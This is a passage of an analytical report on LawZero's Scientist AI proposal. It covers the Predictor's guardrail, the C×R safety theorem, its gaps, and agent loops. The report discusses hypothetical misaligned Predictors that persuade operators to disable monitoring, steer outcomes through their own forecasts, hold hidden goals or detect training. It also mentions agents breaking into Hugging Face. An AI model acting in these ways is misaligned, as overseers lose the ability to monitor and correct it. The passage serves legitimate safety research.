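The Predictor still has to model the effects of its own forecasts. Suppose a bank like Merton's has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, and a 95% chance if it is 95%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which to publish. Under the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the Predictor answers only conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published 5%. Separate scaffolding code then chooses between the accurate forecasts using a rule people can inspect, such as picking the one with less predicted harm. The system still makes a choice that affects the bank, but it does so in readable code rather than inside a neural network.

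### Withholding risky answers

The scaffolding also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before the scaffolding releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, but it also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user so would lead to harm, so the scaffolding withholds the answer.

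The guardrail compares odds on a logarithmic scale, so it measures how many times larger the odds become. A rise in risk from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100, while a rise from 30% to 31% multiplies them by only about 1.05. This makes the guardrail sensitive to answers that turn a remote disaster into a realistic possibility.

The same check could work on an agent's proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The paper treats the Predictor as one part of a safety system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

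Blocking an action may cause harm, whereas withholding an answer usually doesn't. A driverless car in fast traffic, for example, can't do nothing while the guardrail rejects its plans. So someone also has to supply a safe fallback action for agents.

### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a limit the designers set. The argument is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors, such as gradually persuading operators to disable their monitoring.

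Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in each band have about the same training error. Two quantities then matter:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- *C* is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band.

Under the theorem, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R* at every stage of training. Within each band, the dangerous share starts no higher than *R*, and training multiplies it by no more than *C*. The overall chance is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed *C* × *R* either. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

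This is correct but reassuring only if *C* and *R* are small, and the argument that they are is informal. Training does not reward causing harm, so there is no obvious reason it would favor dangerous Predictors, which suggests that *C* is modest. For *R*, Bengio's team describes a mental-health chatbot that could severely harm 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 dangerous moments with each of them. If 1% of equally accurate Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

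The team offers that figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it rate emotional manipulation as harmless. It would miss all 10,000 moments, and *R* would be at least one in a million instead of 10^−20,000. In the paper's appendix, the team accepts that dangerous Predictors could be far less rare if harmful errors happen to be ones a Predictor can make without losing much accuracy.

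Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Sampling random networks doesn't help much either, because almost none of them predict well, and the important question is how many of the accurate ones are dangerous.

The result also depends on the Bayesian posterior, the ideal that the Predictor is trained to approach. This is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from neutral assumptions and all the training data. Bengio's team assumes that nobody has rigged the data. For the system to be safe, the perfect reasoner must also be safe behind the guardrail.

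The theorem measures risk by this reasoner's estimates, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor that overlooks it can still count as safe. An honest Predictor trained on 1920s medicine might well have missed the effect of small amounts of lead on children's intelligence.

A simpler result does not depend on *C*. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the perfect reasoner, and the guarded system should become as safe as that reasoner would be. But we can conclude little from this about a Predictor that is only partly trained, as every real one will be.

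LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty* also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact.

Designers also have to define harm. Bengio's team admits that a definition that held up against a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem, but says its argument doesn't need a perfect one. That is reasonable for a Predictor with no reason to look for loopholes, but a guardrail for agents would have to work against systems that do look for them, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

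### A detailed theory and no working system

*Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments. It sets out what contextualization has to achieve but gives no finished method. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales.

LawZero has published at least one experimental study, listed on its *Research* page, but the study tested ordinary language models. These were Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use similar disturbances in training, so the study bears on whether a model could notice that it is being trained, but provides little evidence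 about whether a Predictor would work.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products will first serve as a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

### Open in which sense?

A question is *logically* open if the known facts do not entail an answer. The spread of agents does not entail that building them was wise, and this would be true even if Bengio had never proposed an alternative. If Scientist AI failed completely, the question would still be open in this sense, since some other design might have worked. A rival program therefore does not affect whether the question is logically open.

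A question is *practically* open if somebody can still choose the alternative. A company that needs software next month cannot choose Scientist AI, because there is no product to buy, but a government or a donor can fund its development. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and the Chinese-language press release *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺* (PR Newswire) announces a joint commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. That is a lot for a research nonprofit, though probably little compared with what the leading companies spend on agents.

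Like feasibility, practical openness is a matter of degree, and it decreases as businesses reorganize their work around agents. Funding Scientist AI can keep open only the choice of what to build next, and developers will make that choice with more information than they had in 2023.

A question is *evidentially* open if we could still get evidence that would help answer it. A working Scientist AI could matter most here, because it could let us compare agents with an equally capable system that does not act, which we cannot yet do. If medical researchers found as many promising drugs with a Predictor as with an agent, those drugs would no longer be a reason to build agents. Experience with Predictors would also give us the first real information about the risks of very capable tools.

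A Predictor that worked in 2028 would show that the people who believed in a non-agentic alternative were right that it was possible, but not that anybody could have built one in 2023 with the techniques and money available then. Failure would be even harder to interpret, since LawZero could fail either because the idea is wrong or because it had too few people and computers.

At the end of 2026, Scientist AI keeps the question slightly open in practice, mainly for people who fund or regulate research. It could later provide evidence on the question, but nobody has built it yet, so there is no comparison to make.

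### Whether the guardrail concedes the argument

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions of agents, and helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. The first use is an alternative to agents, but the second applies only if agents are built. By July 2026, LawZero was also describing "agentic extensions" of the Predictor as the direction of its current research.

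Proposing the guardrail means accepting the prediction that people would build agents, but not that building them was wise. The 2025 paper openly presents it as protection against agents that people might create "despite the risks involved". Bengio still writes that the misbehavior of today's agents comes from the path that companies chose, and that this outcome "is not inevitable".

Developing agentic extensions is a larger concession, because it is inconsistent with the view that nobody should ever build an agent. But Bengio has mostly objected to goals that nobody specified and that developers can't see. That objection might not apply to an agent that has its goals written in readable code and a Predictor checking each action. LawZero can therefore build such an agent and still think the companies were unwise to build agents by imitation and reward.

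A successful guardrail could even make agents the better choice. In the earlier example, a tool was worth 4 points, while an agent with a 10% chance of disaster was worth −11. Suppose a guardrail prevented four out of five disasters and had no downsides. The chance of disaster would fall to 2%, and the agent would be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200, or 5.8 points. The agent would then be better than the tool, partly because of work by people who had opposed agents. It would still have been a mistake to build one before the guardrail existed.

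### Putting the Predictor in a loop

Tallinn's old objection about wrapping a tool in a loop applies here too. A programmer could list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one and start again. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a language model trained purely to predict text can easily be given goals in this way. *Safety from Honesty* also says its guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor inside an agent.

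LawZero answers that such an agent's goals would be in the scaffolding, where an inspector could read them. This helps against accidental goals but much less against deliberately harmful ones, which can also be written in readable code. The scaffolding also brings back the problem in Yudkowsky's example of the patient. The Predictor has no incentive to tell a sick person that they will soon die whatever they do. But a loop that tried out thousands of possible messages, and sent whichever was most likely to end the disease at the lowest cost, might still choose that message. The guardrail could block it, but only if the designers had counted the patient's death as a harm.

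Fornasiere and colleagues would also restrict access to the Predictor. People could ask it factual questions but not questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD. This should make the loop harder to build through a public website. It wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a copy of the Predictor, so a very capable Predictor would need tight security even if it never pursued a goal of its own.

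### Could the Predictor acquire goals by itself?

Another worry is that predicting and acting won't stay separate inside a large network. To predict what a schemer will do, the network has to represent scheming, and part of it might begin to select answers for their effects.

The reply is that representing a goal is different from having one. A historian can predict a general's next move without wanting him to win. Training never rewards the Predictor for acting on a goal, and the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder to sustain. People could also notice something odd in the Explainer's written reasoning. These safeguards are sensible, but Bengio's team concedes that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that the design only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

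The formal definition of consequence invariance also has a gap, which the paper illustrates with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, influenced by the published forecasts. The definition requires a Predictor to treat up and down as mirror images. Such a Predictor can't steer the number toward 10 from wherever it is, because it would also have to steer it toward −10, and it can't do both. But it could steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out many hidden goals but not all of them. Real situations have far more complicated symmetries, and nobody has worked out how much protection they would give.

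### Would anyone use it?

If Gwern is right that people prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, Scientist AI might be safe and still lose to its competitors. *Safety from Honesty* argues that Scientist AI need not be a worse predictor. Contextualized data contain everything in ordinary training text, plus labels, so a Predictor with the same data and computing power could in principle match a language model. The paper does not test this. Its authors do not plan to start from an existing language model, so they would have to pay for all of the training. They have also given up training on real-world results, which is how companies improve their agents.

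Matching an agent at prediction wouldn't make the Predictor equally useful, either. Probabilities are of little use to someone who wants their expense claims filed. The case for the Predictor is stronger in science, where Bengio and colleagues argue that good predictions are enough to design good experiments. The mathematics results that a model produced from single prompts in 2026 give this argument some support.

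The guardrail has to meet a lower standard because it doesn't have to do the agent's job. It could also check an action much faster than a human overseer, which would reduce the pressure to stop checking. But it may have to judge plans from an agent more capable than itself, just as biologists might struggle to judge a DNA sequence from Yudkowsky's oracle. The guardrail must also improve on the monitors developers already have, or developers will have little reason to switch.

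### Two alternatives that need less new science

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for "tool AI" in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. His definition includes self-driving cars, which this report counts as agents, because it depends on control rather than on who acts. He thinks such tools can provide nearly everything people want from AI. He also thinks the United States and China each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building AGI that nobody can control.

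*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, takes a position closer to the center. It describes a scale from models with no influence over what a program does next to systems that write and run their own code without human constraints, and argues that the risk to people grows as users give up control. It concludes that developers should avoid the top of the scale and build semi-autonomous agents, so it does not object to an agent that books restaurants and asks before paying. Other companies' agents broke into Hugging Face the following year, which is consistent with the paper's argument but does not prove it.

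Both proposals are more practically open than Scientist AI, because many of Tegmark's tools already exist and a company can follow Mitchell and colleagues by changing what its agents may do without approval. The difficulty is getting people to accept the restrictions, since Tegmark's proposal depends on governments acting and Mitchell and colleagues' depends on companies tolerating slower agents. Neither would tell us much about a highly capable general system without goals, because neither requires anyone to build one.

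### Results that would strengthen or weaken the case

*Safety from Honesty* suggests the tests in the first two rows of this table. The others follow from the uses LawZero intends.

| Test | Result that would strengthen the case | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a claim is true and whether people say it, in several wordings and languages | The Predictor keeps the two questions apart and answers consistently | It rates popular claims as true because they are popular |
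| Train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy | A determined search finds none | The search finds many, which would refute a small *R* |
| Replay the records of real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face | The guardrail blocks the harm earlier than existing monitors, or with fewer false alarms | It does no better, or blocks so much useful work that people switch it off |
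| Give some scientists a Predictor and others an agent that costs the same to run | Both groups make similar progress | The scientists with agents get much further |
| Repeat the tests on larger Predictors | Accuracy and honesty improve together | Signs of steering or deception appear as the Predictor grows |

A search that finds no dangerous Predictors would be weaker evidence than one that finds many, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. Bengio's team says such tests can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare but can't certify it.

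The trial with scientists is most relevant to the old dispute, since it would measure what agents add to work that matters. Nobody can run it until LawZero or somebody else has a Predictor about as capable as the agents that scientists already use. A trial of the guardrail could come sooner, perhaps in 2027, but it would mainly show how to make agents safer, not whether people could have done without them.
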